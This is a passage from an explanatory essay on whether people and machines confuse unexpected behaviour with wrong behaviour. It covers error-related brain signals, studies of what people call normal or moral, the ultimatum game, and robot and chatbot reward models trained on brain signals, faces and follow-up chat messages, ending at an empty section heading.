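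But empathy could also help people predict what others will do. To expect the tricked player to choose the empty shell, an observer has to keep the player's false belief in mind. In Albrecht and Bellebaum's 2020 experiment, people with higher empathy scores made more consistent predictions in the slow game. In the 2021 experiment, people with lower scores became less sure of their predictions as the session went on, but only in trials with a trick. Albrecht suggests that they tired of keeping track of the false belief.

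In both experiments, empathy scores provided no further information about the dip once the researchers had accounted for expectation. Empathy most likely helped people form expectations, which then affected the dip. This is not certain, since empathy and expectation were related and the questionnaire relied on self-report. Still, it would be a mistake to treat a large dip as a sign of sympathy for the player or annoyance with him.

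It is also unclear how far these results apply to watching machines. Albrecht cites a 2009 experiment by Fukushima and Hiraki in which empathy was related to brain responses when people watched other humans, but not when they watched computer programs. A nurse may not need much empathy to predict the robot, but she needs to know what information it has. If she knows that it reads names and not hospital numbers, the stop may not surprise her.

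### Small and large mistakes at the piano

In the shell game, a choice is either right or wrong, but most mistakes outside the laboratory vary in size. If a brain response reflects how bad an action is, it should grow with the size of the mistake. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2023), in *Slip or fallacy?*, tested this with pianists, first while they played and then while others watched them.

In the first experiment, 21 pianists played short pieces that required large jumps of the right hand. The researchers set the tempo slightly faster than each pianist had practiced, to provoke mistakes. They also muted the keyboard. Small mistakes were one white key from the correct note, and large mistakes were two. The ERN was deeper after small mistakes than after correct notes, and deepest after large ones. Pianists also took about 8 milliseconds longer to play the next note after a large mistake than after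 a small one.

For the second experiment, 23 other pianists memorized one of the pieces. They watched 60 silent videos of it, filmed from above during the first experiment, and counted the mistakes. Their oMN was larger after mistakes than after correct notes, but it did not differ reliably between small and large mistakes (*p* = 0.48).

How often the mistakes occurred helps explain the difference between the two groups. The table shows the surprise of each mistake, calculated as −log *p*, where *p* is its frequency, alongside the average voltage. A more negative voltage means a deeper dip.

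| Note | Surprise when playing | Voltage when playing | Surprise when watching | Voltage when watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 bits | −1.07 µV | 0.1 bits | −0.44 µV |
| One key off | 5.0 bits | −1.87 µV | 4.6 bits | −1.19 µV |
| Two keys off | 6.1 bits | −3.16 µV | 5.1 bits | −1.35 µV |

Surprise alone could explain the whole pattern in the observers. The two kinds of mistake were almost equally rare, and both were far rarer than correct notes. They also produced similar voltages, which differed from those for correct notes. Albrecht and Bellebaum likewise found that the frequency of each kind of note explained the observers' responses just as well as its correctness did. The oMN differed between correct and incorrect notes, but the experiment does not show that correctness caused the difference.

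Surprise explains the dip less well for the players. A small mistake was almost 5 bits more surprising than a correct note, and the dip was 0.8 microvolts deeper. A large mistake was only about 1 bit more surprising than a small one, but the dip deepened by a further 1.3 microvolts. The surprise figures assume that pianists expect mistakes as often as they make them, which may not be true of a passage they know to be hard. But when the researchers accounted for how difficult each note was and how hesitantly the pianist played it, the size of the mistake still explained the dip better than surprise did.

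The observers' result is weaker evidence than the players', because failing to find a difference does not show that there was none. Observers counted too few mistakes in about three-quarters of the videos. They may have seen that a finger had landed wrongly without seeing how far off it was. Their instructions also gave them no reason to care about the distance, since large and small mistakes each added one to the count. When Albrecht and Bellebaum compared the two groups directly, the effect of the type of note differed between playing and watching, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and they had planned the comparison as exploratory.

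### A signal that something must change

Albrecht proposes that the medial frontal cortex produces a "need-to-adapt signal", which grows with the size of the change a person has to make to an action or a prediction. For example, a pianist who misses a note by two keys has to move her hand farther to reach the next note than one who misses by one key. The observers could not correct the pianist's hand movement, but they could revise what they expected of the player.

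This would reconcile the two main theories of the signal, because Holroyd and Coles's theory is about correcting actions and Alexander and Brown's is about correcting predictions. It also fits the knot experiment, where people who saw the red bowline tied correctly had nothing to correct in their own knot-tying, but their prediction about the actress was wrong. Schiffer and colleagues had more tentatively suggested something similar, that the medial frontal region helps register that a person's model of events needs updating.

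Albrecht developed the proposal partly to explain the piano results, so they can't also serve as a test of it. It is flexible enough to fit almost any outcome. If observers respond to the size of a mistake, one can say they were preparing to act, and if they don't, one can say they only had to revise a prediction. Researchers can test the proposal only if they specify in advance what the observer will have to change.

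Studies in which observers have something at stake don't settle the matter. Albrecht cites Marco-Pallarés and colleagues (2010), who found that people competing with someone showed the response usually associated with bad feedback when the other person won. She takes such results as evidence that the response depends on what an outcome means for the observer. But a rival's win is also unwelcome, so the response might reflect displeasure rather than a need to adapt. And de Bruijn and von Rhein (2012) found that the oMN after another person's mistakes was about the same whether people were cooperating or competing.

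A better test would let some observers intervene. Albrecht suggests joint tasks, such as a duet, in which one person can make up for the other's mistake. She also suggests using more than two sizes of mistake and telling observers beforehand how skilled the player is, so that researchers can vary severity and expectation separately. On the ward, one nurse could hold a button that stops the robot while another watches through a window. If Albrecht is right, the first nurse's response should grow with the size of the robot's mistake, while the second nurse's should depend mainly on how unexpected the mistake was.

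Even if the theory passed that test, the signal would not show whether the robot, the nurse's expectations or both have to change. A dip could occur when the robot correctly stops for a mismatched label or when it gives a dose to the wrong patient. In the first case, the nurse's prediction was wrong and the robot should keep behaving the same way. In the second, the robot has to change, and the nurse also has to stop assuming that it is reliable.

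## Do people treat unusual behavior as wrong?

If the nurse says, "I expected the robot to hand over the medicine," she may be reporting a failed prediction or making a complaint. A predictive expectation is what someone thinks will happen, while a normative expectation is what someone thinks others ought to do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* likewise separates expectations about what people should do from merely statistical ones. A nurse may predict that a doctor will be late on Monday and still think he should be on time, or predict that a visitor will bring grapes without thinking that he has to.

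In everyday English, people can easily describe unusual behavior as if it were wrong, and vice versa. If a nurse says of a robot, "It isn't supposed to do that," she seems to be citing a rule, but she may only mean that the robot has never done it before. A colleague who thinks a pharmacist cut a corner may tactfully call the result "unexpected" when he means "unacceptable".

In 2009, Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested how expectations about other people affect choices in a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. They told some players what most earlier players had done, some what most earlier players thought one ought to do, and some both. When the two messages conflicted, players mostly followed what others had done, but this doesn't show that they had come to think selfishness was right.

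### What people mean by "normal"

In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as how much television a person watches in a day. A third estimated the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave the normal amount. The answers for television averaged 4 hours for the average amount, 2.3 for the ideal and 3 for the normal. So people seemed to think that the average person watches more television than is normal.

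The amount people called normal fell between their estimates of the average and their ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. Both predicted the normal amount, but the average did so more strongly (coefficients of 0.70 and 0.33). In one exception, people thought that the average person cheats on taxes by about $605 and that the normal amount is $637, even though their ideal was far lower. Bear and Knobe had also chosen quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ.

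A later experiment tested whether learning what is good changes what people call normal. The researchers invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed people 100 of them for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one worked. They varied which lengths were common and which earned an A. People then adjusted a picture until it looked like a normal stagnar, and their choices moved toward both the common lengths and the good ones. A comparison group made an average stagnar instead, and their choices moved slightly away from the good lengths, so the first group had not simply misremembered the average.

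These experiments show that ideas about what is good affect what people call normal, but not that learning what is common changes what people think is right. They also make "that's not normal" hard to interpret as feedback, because the speaker may have blended what is common with what is good. In a newspaper essay, *Caught in the normalisation trap*, Bear and Knobe add that people can tell unusual behavior from deviant behavior, but that this takes some discipline and most of the time people don't stop to do it.

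### Common behavior seems more moral

*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) directly tested whether frequency affects moral judgment. In nine experiments, people judged altruistic and selfish choices, and the researchers varied how many others made the same choice. People judged both kinds of behavior as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common than when they were rare.

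The people in these experiments gave less credit for generosity when it was rare than when it was common. This result for altruism is the more surprising of the two, because someone who gives when nobody else does might seem to deserve extra credit.

Lindström and colleagues found that a formula from research on conformity, social impact theory, could explain the judgments. It states that the influence of a group is

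influence = s × N^t

where *N* is the number of people, *s* is the strength of each person's influence, and *t* is less than 1, so each additional person matters less than the one before. If *t* is one half, four people have twice the influence of one person, and it takes sixteen to double that again. In computer simulations, populations that judged in this way kept the same moral norms for long periods and then changed them suddenly. Karolinska Institutet (2017), where some of the researchers worked, quoted Lindström as suggesting that the heuristic could explain why moral attitudes change over time.

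The association also appears outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* used a survey of more than 35,000 people in 31 European countries, who rated eight questionable behaviors, including casual sex and cheating on taxes. People tended to find a behavior more justified if they thought it was more frequent. This held both across different people's ratings of the same behavior and across one person's ratings of different behaviors. A survey can't show which belief came first. For example, people who cheat on their taxes may both excuse cheating and assume that everybody does it.

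People seem to infer what is moral from what is common, and what is common from what is moral. Participants in Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) made both inferences, and they also confused what was common with what was moral in memory tasks. A nurse who reads that most wards let robots hand over mismatched medicine could therefore later remember reading that wards should let them.

*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 2,671 people in which participants learned how common a behavior was. They changed their beliefs about what others approve of and also their own moral beliefs. The first change is often reasonable. If most nurses on a ward double-check every label, they probably approve of doing so. Their approval may be some evidence that double-checking is right, but it is harder to see why it should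 settle the question.

### Children and the habits of groups

Children are more likely than adults to treat unusual behavior as wrong. In 2017, Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told children and adults about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who had different but harmless habits, such as playing with different toys. They then introduced a Hibble who behaved like a Glerk. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children between 4 and 13 thought it was bad for the Hibble to differ from its group. The disapproval declined with age, and adults did not share it. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* notes that children explain such disapproval in the language of rules, for example "that's not allowed".

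The children had no reason to think that anyone would suffer if a Hibble played with the wrong toy. But they may have meant something weaker by "wrong" than an adult does when condemning theft. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, children between 4 and 9 said it was wrong for members of unfamiliar animal species, as well as members of social groups, to behave in a way that was not typical of their kind. Animals can hardly have a duty to be typical, so some of these children may have meant that the animal was a poor example of its species, in the sense that a drawing of a horse with five legs is wrong.

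Shtulman and Phillips (2018), in *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, note that young children call improbable events impossible and have similar difficulty telling immoral acts from merely unconventional ones. That seems to conflict with Turiel's finding that even young children think hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it. The methods may explain the difference. A child asked only whether an act is wrong can use the word for any irregularity, whereas Turiel also asked whether the act would be all right under another rule.

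### Broken patterns and people who stand out

Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues have suggested that people dislike irregularity in general, whether in people or in shapes on a screen. In *Deviancy aversion and social norms*, Gollwitzer (2022) calls this deviancy aversion and defines it as a negative feeling in response to a broken pattern. In experiments published in 2017, Gollwitzer, Marshall, Wang and Bargh showed participants images such as a row of triangles with one out of line. They measured how much more discomfort, annoyance and anxiety participants reported at broken patterns than at intact ones, and compared this with participants' reactions to unusual people.

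| Reaction to unusual people | Participants | Correlation with dislike of broken patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort with stigmatized people (United States) | 98 | 0.53 |
| Discomfort with stigmatized people (China) | 197 | 0.54 |
| Dislike of someone who broke a norm in an imaginary society | 108 | 0.33 |
| Discomfort about meeting very rich or very intelligent people | 108 | 0.25 |
| Openly expressed prejudice against Black people (United States) | 138 | 0.18 |

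Judging by the squared correlations, dislike of broken patterns accounts for about 28 percent of the variation in the American participants' discomfort with stigmatized people, but only about 3 percent of the variation in openly expressed racial prejudice. The larger figure is probably too high, because participants rated shapes and people on the same questions, and anyone inclined to give high ratings would have given them to both. The experiment on racial prejudice used different measures.

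Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to be intelligent, so the discomfort with very intelligent people suggests that people can feel uneasy about someone unusual without objecting morally. However, the researchers did not ask for moral judgments in that experiment.

In two studies published in 2020, with 404 participants, Gollwitzer, Martel, Bargh and Chang found that people who disliked broken patterns more also condemned moral violations more severely, including violations that harmed someone. These people were also more willing than others to tolerate the same acts when the researchers described the acts as common in another society. That would make sense if they condemned the acts partly for being unusual, since the harm had not changed. But people may also assume that an act does less damage in a society that is used to it.

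In a more direct test in the 2022 paper, researchers tried to increase people's deviancy aversion. Participants then felt worse about norm violations, but the researchers found no convincing change in how much they valued the norms. Unusualness may therefore affect people's immediate feelings more easily than the judgments they endorse. A system that learned from the nurse's facial expressions would pick up those immediate feelings.

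### Impure or just strange?

A similar problem affects a long-running dispute about moral purity. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, holds that people have several kinds of moral concerns, including harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers have often studied purity with stories about strange private acts that hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dead dog, but studied harm with stories about murder or abuse.

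In *Impure or Just Weird?* (2015), Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney reported that people rated the standard purity stories as weirder and less severe than the standard harm stories. People who judge a murderer and a dog-eater differently may therefore be responding to how strange or serious the acts are, rather than to purity. A fair comparison would need strange harms, such as slapping a stranger with a frozen trout, and familiar impurities of equal severity.

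Gray thinks harm underlies moral judgment generally. Schein and Gray defended this view in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement* (2015), an essay on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, and Haidt, Graham and Ditto replied there later that year. They argued that Gray and his colleagues had tested a caricature of moral foundations theory, in which each concern works in isolation from the others. The actual theory allows people to see an impure act as harmful too, so finding that they do doesn't refute it. They also pointed out that "harm is central", which they accept, is a much weaker claim than "all morality is about harm". These are fair complaints about Gray's larger theory, but they don't refute the objection that the original purity stories were too strange to compare with the harm stories.

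Later experiments have tested strangeness more directly. Rottman and Young (2019) found that the frequency and size of an act affect people's judgments of harmful acts much more than their judgments of impure acts. A defender of Gray and Keeney could attribute this difference to strangeness too, because people may find a bizarre act equally shocking in any amount. Boots (2025), in *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity*, tested that explanation on 314 people by adding acts that were both weird and harmful. Size affected judgments of weird harms, as it did for ordinary harms, but not judgments of impure acts.

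So strangeness probably does not explain why the size of an impure act matters so little. But this was a single master's project, and it concerned only one difference between harm and purity. People could still condemn a weird harm more than an ordinary one of the same size.

### Does an unrelated bad feeling make judgments harsher?

If people easily mistook a bad feeling for a moral objection, a bad feeling from an unrelated source should make them condemn acts more severely. Psychologists have tested this with incidental disgust, which is disgust caused by something other than the act, such as a foul smell in the room. *Harm mediates the disgust-immorality link* (Schein, 2016) describes two versions of the claim. The stronger version is that disgust can make people condemn acts they would otherwise have thought morally neutral, and the weaker is that it only makes them harsher about acts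 they already thought wrong.

In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies of whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher. On average, it made them harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which is less than a fifth of a point on a 7-point scale if the standard deviation is 1.5 points. Disgusting tastes and smells had the largest effects. But studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the average effect disappeared (−0.01). In 2020, eleven laboratories repeated a well-known experiment in which a bitter drink had made moral judgments harsher. They tested more than 1,000 participants and did not find the effect.

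These results make it less likely that just any passing discomfort leads people to condemn an act. But they provide little evidence about disgust or surprise at the act itself. A nurse who smells disinfectant has an obvious explanation for feeling slightly sick. If the robot's stop startles her, the stop is the cause of her discomfort, so she may find it harder to keep that feeling out of her judgment.

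### Unfair offers and unexpectedly low offers

Researchers can use the ultimatum game to compare unfairness with surprise numerically. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, the money is divided that way. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. People often refuse offers well below half, although someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

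The usual explanation is that they dislike unequal shares. But people also tend to expect offers near half, so a low offer is usually both unfair and unexpected. Luke Chang and Alan Sanfey separated the two in *Great Expectations* (2013) by measuring what responders expected and comparing two models of their choices. In simplified form, for an offer of *x* dollars out of 10, the models are

value of accepting = x − a × (10 − 2x), if the offer is below half

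value of accepting = x − b × (E − x), if the offer is below *E*

In the first model, 10 − 2*x* is how much more the proposer would get than the responder, and *a* is how much the responder minds that gap. In the second, *E* is the offer the responder expected, and *b* is how much the responder minds getting less than that. Refusing is worth 0, so responders should refuse whenever accepting is worth less.

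Suppose the proposer offers $3. If *a* is 1, accepting is worth 3 − 4 = −1 in the first model, which predicts that the responder will refuse whatever they expected. If *b* is 2, the second model also gives −1 for a responder who expected $5, but it gives 3 for one who expected $3 and predicts that this responder will accept. The models make different predictions for people who expected the unfair offer they received.

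Chang and Sanfey found that the model based on expectations explained people's choices better. In brain scans, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex tracked how far offers were from what people expected, which fits the evidence that this region responds to unpredicted outcomes.

People who expect low offers could differ from others in many ways, so it matters whether changing someone's expectations also changes their choices. Sanfey reported in 2009 that responders accepted more low offers after learning that such offers were typical. In a 2013 experiment by Ting Xiang and colleagues, people who first received high offers were more likely to refuse medium ones than those who first received low offers. The medium offers were the same for both groups, so the difference must have come from what they were used to.

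Still, the ultimatum game does not show that people confuse the unexpected with the wrong. People rarely refuse unexpectedly generous offers, so surprise alone doesn't explain refusals. It also matters whether the offer is higher or lower than expected. The responders' expectations may also have been partly normative. Someone who says she expects $5 may be predicting what most people offer, or she may mean that a decent person would offer half.

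Refusing an offer is also different from judging it unfair. Someone who learns that everyone offers $3 may accept because holding out seems pointless, and still think everyone is being unfair. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to ask responders separately what they think others will offer, what others ought to offer, and whether this particular offer was wrong.

### When unusualness is evidence of a wrong

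People are sometimes right to be suspicious of unusual behavior, because some customs survive after people have tried the alternatives and dropped them. A new nurse who sees everyone check a wristband twice has good reason to do the same, even before she knows why.

On a hypothetical hospital ward, 50 of every 1,000 actions are wrong. Half of the wrong actions are unusual, compared with a tenth of the acceptable ones, so 25 wrong actions and 95 acceptable ones are unusual. An unusual action therefore has a 21 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 5 percent for actions in general. This gives a nurse good reason to look more closely at an unusual action, but nearly four in five unusual actions are acceptable.

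The argument depends on wrong actions being unusual more often than acceptable ones are. If staff leave medicine unattended every day, the nurse who locks it away stands out, and suspicion would fall on the wrong person. The number of people who follow a custom can also mislead. If thirty nurses copied one senior colleague without thinking, their agreement provides little more evidence than that colleague's opinion alone.

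People may also think customs are better than they are. Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, studied 629 children and adults and found evidence that this tendency comes partly from how people explain regularities. For example, someone asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day may think of the beauty of roses and overlook the history of the custom. Giving roses then seems like a good thing to do. But if the custom began by accident or because it suited florists, its popularity is weaker evidence that people should follow it.

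A custom can also create an obligation because people rely on it. Suppose the robot has brought the morning medicine at eight o'clock for a year, and the nurses have arranged breakfast around it. Then, after a software update, the robot brings it at nine without warning. Nine may be just as good a time, but the nurses can reasonably complain that someone should have told them. The departure from custom is itself part of what makes the act wrong, not just a sign that something else might be wrong. Notice a week earlier would have answered most of the complaint, so the obligation is often to warn people before changing the custom rather than to keep it forever.

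But reliance doesn't justify every custom. On the ward that washes patients last if they have no visitors, other patients' families may have planned their mornings around the early wash. They could reasonably ask for notice of a change, but not for the unfair order to continue. The nurse at the bedside had come to rely on the robot handing over each dose, but she relied on it to bring the right medicine to the right patient, so a month of uninterrupted deliveries doesn't entitle her to a dose when the names don't match.

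## What does a machine learn from brain signals, faces and chat replies?

A nurse who had to rate every delivery would have less time for her patients. Engineers have therefore tried to train machines on implicit feedback, meaning reactions that people did not intend as an evaluation, such as brain activity, facial expressions and follow-up messages. Researchers still have to decide what each reaction counts as, usually when they label the examples a machine will learn from. Many of their labels don't distinguish unexpected behavior from wrong behavior.

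### From a brain response to a reward

Engineers call brain responses to perceived errors error-related potentials (ErrPs), and they call a program that tries to detect them in a single recording a decoder. To train a decoder, researchers have people watch a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. They cut the EEG recordings into short segments that start when the person sees what the robot did, and label each segment "error" or "no error" according to the robot's action. The decoder estimates the probability that each segment contains an error response, and training reduces the loss, which is −log of the probability it gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss for a segment labeled "error" is about 0.1 if the decoder gave "error" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1.

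Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained decoders on recordings from 12 people, each segment lasting two seconds. They tested every person with a decoder trained on the other 11, and for most people it was right 70 to 90 percent of the time. They then turned its output into a reward for a robot:

reward = 1 − p

Here *p* is the decoder's estimate of the probability of an error response, so the robot receives a reward of 0.1 when *p* is 90 percent and 0.9 when it is 10 percent. The researchers combined this reward with ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

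The robot was a simulated arm that had to pick up a red can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The researchers also trained one arm on a "sparse" reward, which covered only success and collisions, and another on a "dense" reward, which added hand-designed credit for staying close to an ideal path. In the last third of training, the arm with the brain-based reward succeeded in 39% of its attempts, compared with 54% for the dense reward and 0% for the sparse one. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 39 percentage points for the brain-based reward and 45 for the dense one.

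So an imperfect decoder may help a robot that otherwise gets almost no guidance. It is less clear what the people contributed, because none of them reacted to this simulated arm while it learned. The researchers replayed recordings from a dataset that Ehrlich and Cheng published in 2019, so something other than a person's opinion of the arm had to determine which recording accompanied each movement. Nobody had watched the arm pass the cereal box, though Kim, Shin and Lee suggest that the feedback taught it people's unspoken preference for keeping clear of obstacles.

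The errors in those recordings were also unexpected, so the decoder learned to separate wrong, unexpected actions from correct, expected ones. The researchers never tested it on an action that was good but unfamiliar.

### A safe detour and a familiar fault

Suppose the designers of the care robot use the same reward. Their decoder responds to 80 percent of unexpected actions and 20 percent of expected ones, whether the actions are good or bad. For simplicity, *p* is 1 when the decoder responds and 0 when it doesn't.

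| Action | Decoder responds | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the usual safe route | 20% | 0.8 |
| Making a safe detour around a wet floor, for the first time | 80% | 0.2 |
| Brushing against patients on crutches, as it does every day | 20% | 0.8 |
| Knocking over a drip stand, for the first time | 80% | 0.2 |

The safe detour gets a reward of 0.2 and the familiar fault gets 0.8, so training on this reward would favor the fault. If the nurses saw the detour often enough to expect it, its reward would rise to 0.8 even though the route was the same. But a robot that had already learned to avoid detours would give them little chance to get used to one.

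The usual accuracy test would not reveal the problem. In recordings where every error is unexpected and every correct action is expected, this decoder would be right 80 percent of the time, which is in the middle of the range that Kim, Shin and Lee report.

Other rewards might offset this. If the designers multiply the brain-based reward by a weight *w*, the familiar fault scores 0.6*w* higher than the detour, which is 0.06 when *w* is 0.1 and 0.42 when it is 0.7. A penalty for touching patients that is larger than this gap would still teach the robot to keep its distance. But designers want human feedback mainly for things they can't easily write into the reward themselves, and in those cases they would have no such penalty.

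The 80 and 20 percent figures are invented, and a real decoder may respond to more than surprise. But in the studies of knots and shell games, an observer's brain response depended heavily on expectation, so designers would need evidence before assuming that their decoder responds to merit.

### Two later papers on the same recordings

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same dataset in November 2025 but changed the formula:

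reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

An action now gets no reward from the decoder when *p* is 0.5 and loses reward when an error response is more likely than not. In the ward example, the detour would score −0.3 and the familiar fault +0.3 before multiplying by α. The gap is still 0.6, so the new formula would not remove the bias.

The simulated arm succeeded in 22% of its attempts without brain signals, 37% with α at 0.3, and 14% with α at 0.5. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that a high weight amplified the noise in the decoder's output and made the arm too cautious. The arm had the fewest collisions on average with α at 0.5, though the number varied widely. In the earlier study, the arm learned best with the largest weight tested, 0.7. The two studies used different formulas and lengths of training, so their weights aren't directly comparable, but a designer still could not safely copy a setting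 from either.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, December 2025) is a master's thesis by the lead author of the other two papers. It reports the same experiment with the 0.39 success rate and has the same table of results, so it is not independent evidence.

Neither paper varied expectation separately from correctness. That would have required recordings of people watching unexpected correct actions and expected mistakes. The November paper varied α, but that changes only how strongly the robot follows the signal, whatever the signal means.

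### What counts as an error in a video of a face

A camera would be easier to use on a ward than a cap of electrodes. Since 2024, researchers have run a competition called ERR@HRI, in which teams build models that detect robot errors from people's reactions. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) provided data from 23 employees who talked to a robotic well-being coach at work. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. The latest edition, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), used webcam videos of people watching short clips of robots and humans.

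The table gives the scores of the organizers' baseline models. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes.

| Year | What counted as a positive case | Baseline score |
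|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The robot interrupted, did not respond or gave an unsuitable answer | Macro F1 0.54 |
| 2024 | The user looked confused, uncertain, distressed or uncomfortable | Macro F1 0.57 |
| 2025 | The robot departed from its designed behavior | AUC 0.59 |
| 2025 | The user interrupted to correct a mismatch with what they expected | AUC 0.70 |
| 2026 | The person was watching a failure | Macro F1 0.50 |
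| 2026 | The person predicted that the action would end badly | AUC 0.56 |

Some of the competing teams beat these baselines. But even a perfect score would not show that a model could recognize disapproval, because none of the labels represents a judgment that the robot did something wrong. The 2024 label for awkwardness covers both confused and distressed users.

Cao and colleagues separated the designers' view of an error from the user's. They counted 414 departures from the robots' design and 224 interruptions by users, and noted that a robot can work as designed and still make an error from the user's perspective. On the ward, a nurse would have marked a correct stop as an error only by interrupting it, so silent disapproval would have gone unrecorded. When the baseline models ran continuously on 20 test sessions, they detected 40 percent of the departures from design, with 163 false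 alarms, and 29 percent of the interruptions, with 97 false alarms.

In the 2026 data on failures, 45 people watched 40 clips in which something went wrong and 6 in which nothing did. Each video of a viewer was labelled by the clip they were watching, so someone who laughed at a failure and someone who was appalled by it got the same label. About 87 percent of the test videos showed people watching failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would be right that often. The baseline model's F1 score was 0.89 for failures but only 0.11 for the other clips.

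The other 2026 task used clips that stopped before the outcome, and the label was the viewer's own prediction. This label measures what the viewer expected to happen, but not whether they approved of the action.

Other recent work labels reactions similarly. *Why the face?* (2025) showed people ten videos of human failures, ten of robot failures and ten controls, and defined errors as "actions not as intended", such as a robot falling over while playing soccer. In its simpler task, *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) labeled every video frame after a robot's first error as an error frame. A model could do well on such labels by detecting changes in how people sit later in a session, whatever they think of the robot.

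### When people notice a mistake but do not show it

Researchers can ask people for their judgment instead of guessing it. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, had 40 people talk to a robot that explained recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant remark. After each reply to the robot, people pressed a button to show whether they thought it had made a mistake or said something inappropriate. They reported a problem in 27 percent of the exchanges.

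The best model the researchers trained on people's faces had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The same general method reached 0.78 on short internet clips of obviously confused people, so it could recognize a strong expression. Seventeen human judges who watched 20 silent clips of the conversations were right 56 percent of the time on average, but would have scored 70 percent by always answering "no mistake". They agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

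Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. They acknowledge that the button may have made facial feedback unnecessary and that participants probably expected mistakes that had no consequences for them. A nurse with a patient in pain might show more on their face, but the result is another reason not to count a blank face as approval.

### A coffee robot in a hallway

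People showed much more in *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), by Stiber, Khan and colleagues, who put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. The 49 participants reacted visibly or audibly to 42 of its 43 errors. This is compatible with the recipe study, because the hallway participants could speak, lean in or help the robot, and the researchers coding the videos could see what had gone wrong.

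Some participants also treated deliberate actions as errors. The robot gripped cups tightly so that it would not drop them, and it took two at a time so that a full one would not be too hot to hold. A machine that learned from these reactions might loosen its grip or serve coffee in a single cup. A short explanation might have been enough, as with the care robot's stop.

People also reacted when things went right. Seven people came back to use the robot, and three of them reacted when an error they had seen before did not happen. One said, "oh it worked this time", and another smiled and gave a thumbs up. A detector that responded to any strong reaction would have marked these successes as errors.

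Smiles did little to distinguish errors from other moments. People smiled during 60 percent of the errors, and they smiled at other times in 62 percent of the visits. They looked shocked during 23 percent of the errors, and at other times in only 3 percent of the visits. They grimaced during 21 percent of the errors and never at other times. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because an error is much shorter than a visit. Shock and grimaces do look like better signs that something has gone wrong, but shock could mean only that people did not expect it.

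Stiber and colleagues define a robot error as a mismatch between the robot's actions and the user's mental model of the interaction. This definition helps find moments when a person needs an explanation, but it also counts the care robot's correct stop as an error. A robot trained to avoid such errors would learn to do whatever people already expect.

Being in a group made people's reactions harder to interpret. Groups commented on the cause or nature of 96 percent of the errors they saw, compared with 15 percent for people on their own, but they also talked about unrelated things far more often. A nurse who laughs with a colleague when the robot stops may be laughing about something else.

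### Turning chat replies into scores

People can explain what they mean in a chat, but they often don't. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, built a reward model from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used a language model to judge, from each user's next message, how satisfied the user was with the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82 percent expressed no clear opinion, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive.

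For the main dataset, the language model sorted messages into five classes. The researchers discarded the neutral class and gave the others scores from 1 to 4, for rejecting the answer, correcting it, engaging with it positively and expressing clear satisfaction. This left about 186,000 examples. The reward model learns the probability that the user's score *y* for an answer will exceed each level, and adds these up:

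R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the answer gets a reward of 2.4. On some tests the resulting model matched or beat reward models trained on deliberate comparisons, so follow-up messages do contain useful information.

The researchers' stated rule is to label unclear messages neutral and leave them out. But under their instructions, the language model may instead label an unclear message based on the chatbot's answer, as positive engagement if the answer was good or as a rejection if it was poor. A user who types "Okay, next question" could therefore be recorded as pleased or dissatisfied, depending on how the language model rated the answer. The researchers also reclassified about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because the messages closely resembled approving ones nearby in the same conversation.

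Clear messages can also mislead. Users sometimes complained when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3 percent of the data. The correction raised their smaller model's score on preferring justified refusals from 28.5 to 90.4 percent, but lowered its score on preferring helpful answers to harmless requests from 97.0 to 72.0 percent.

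### "Why did you do that?"

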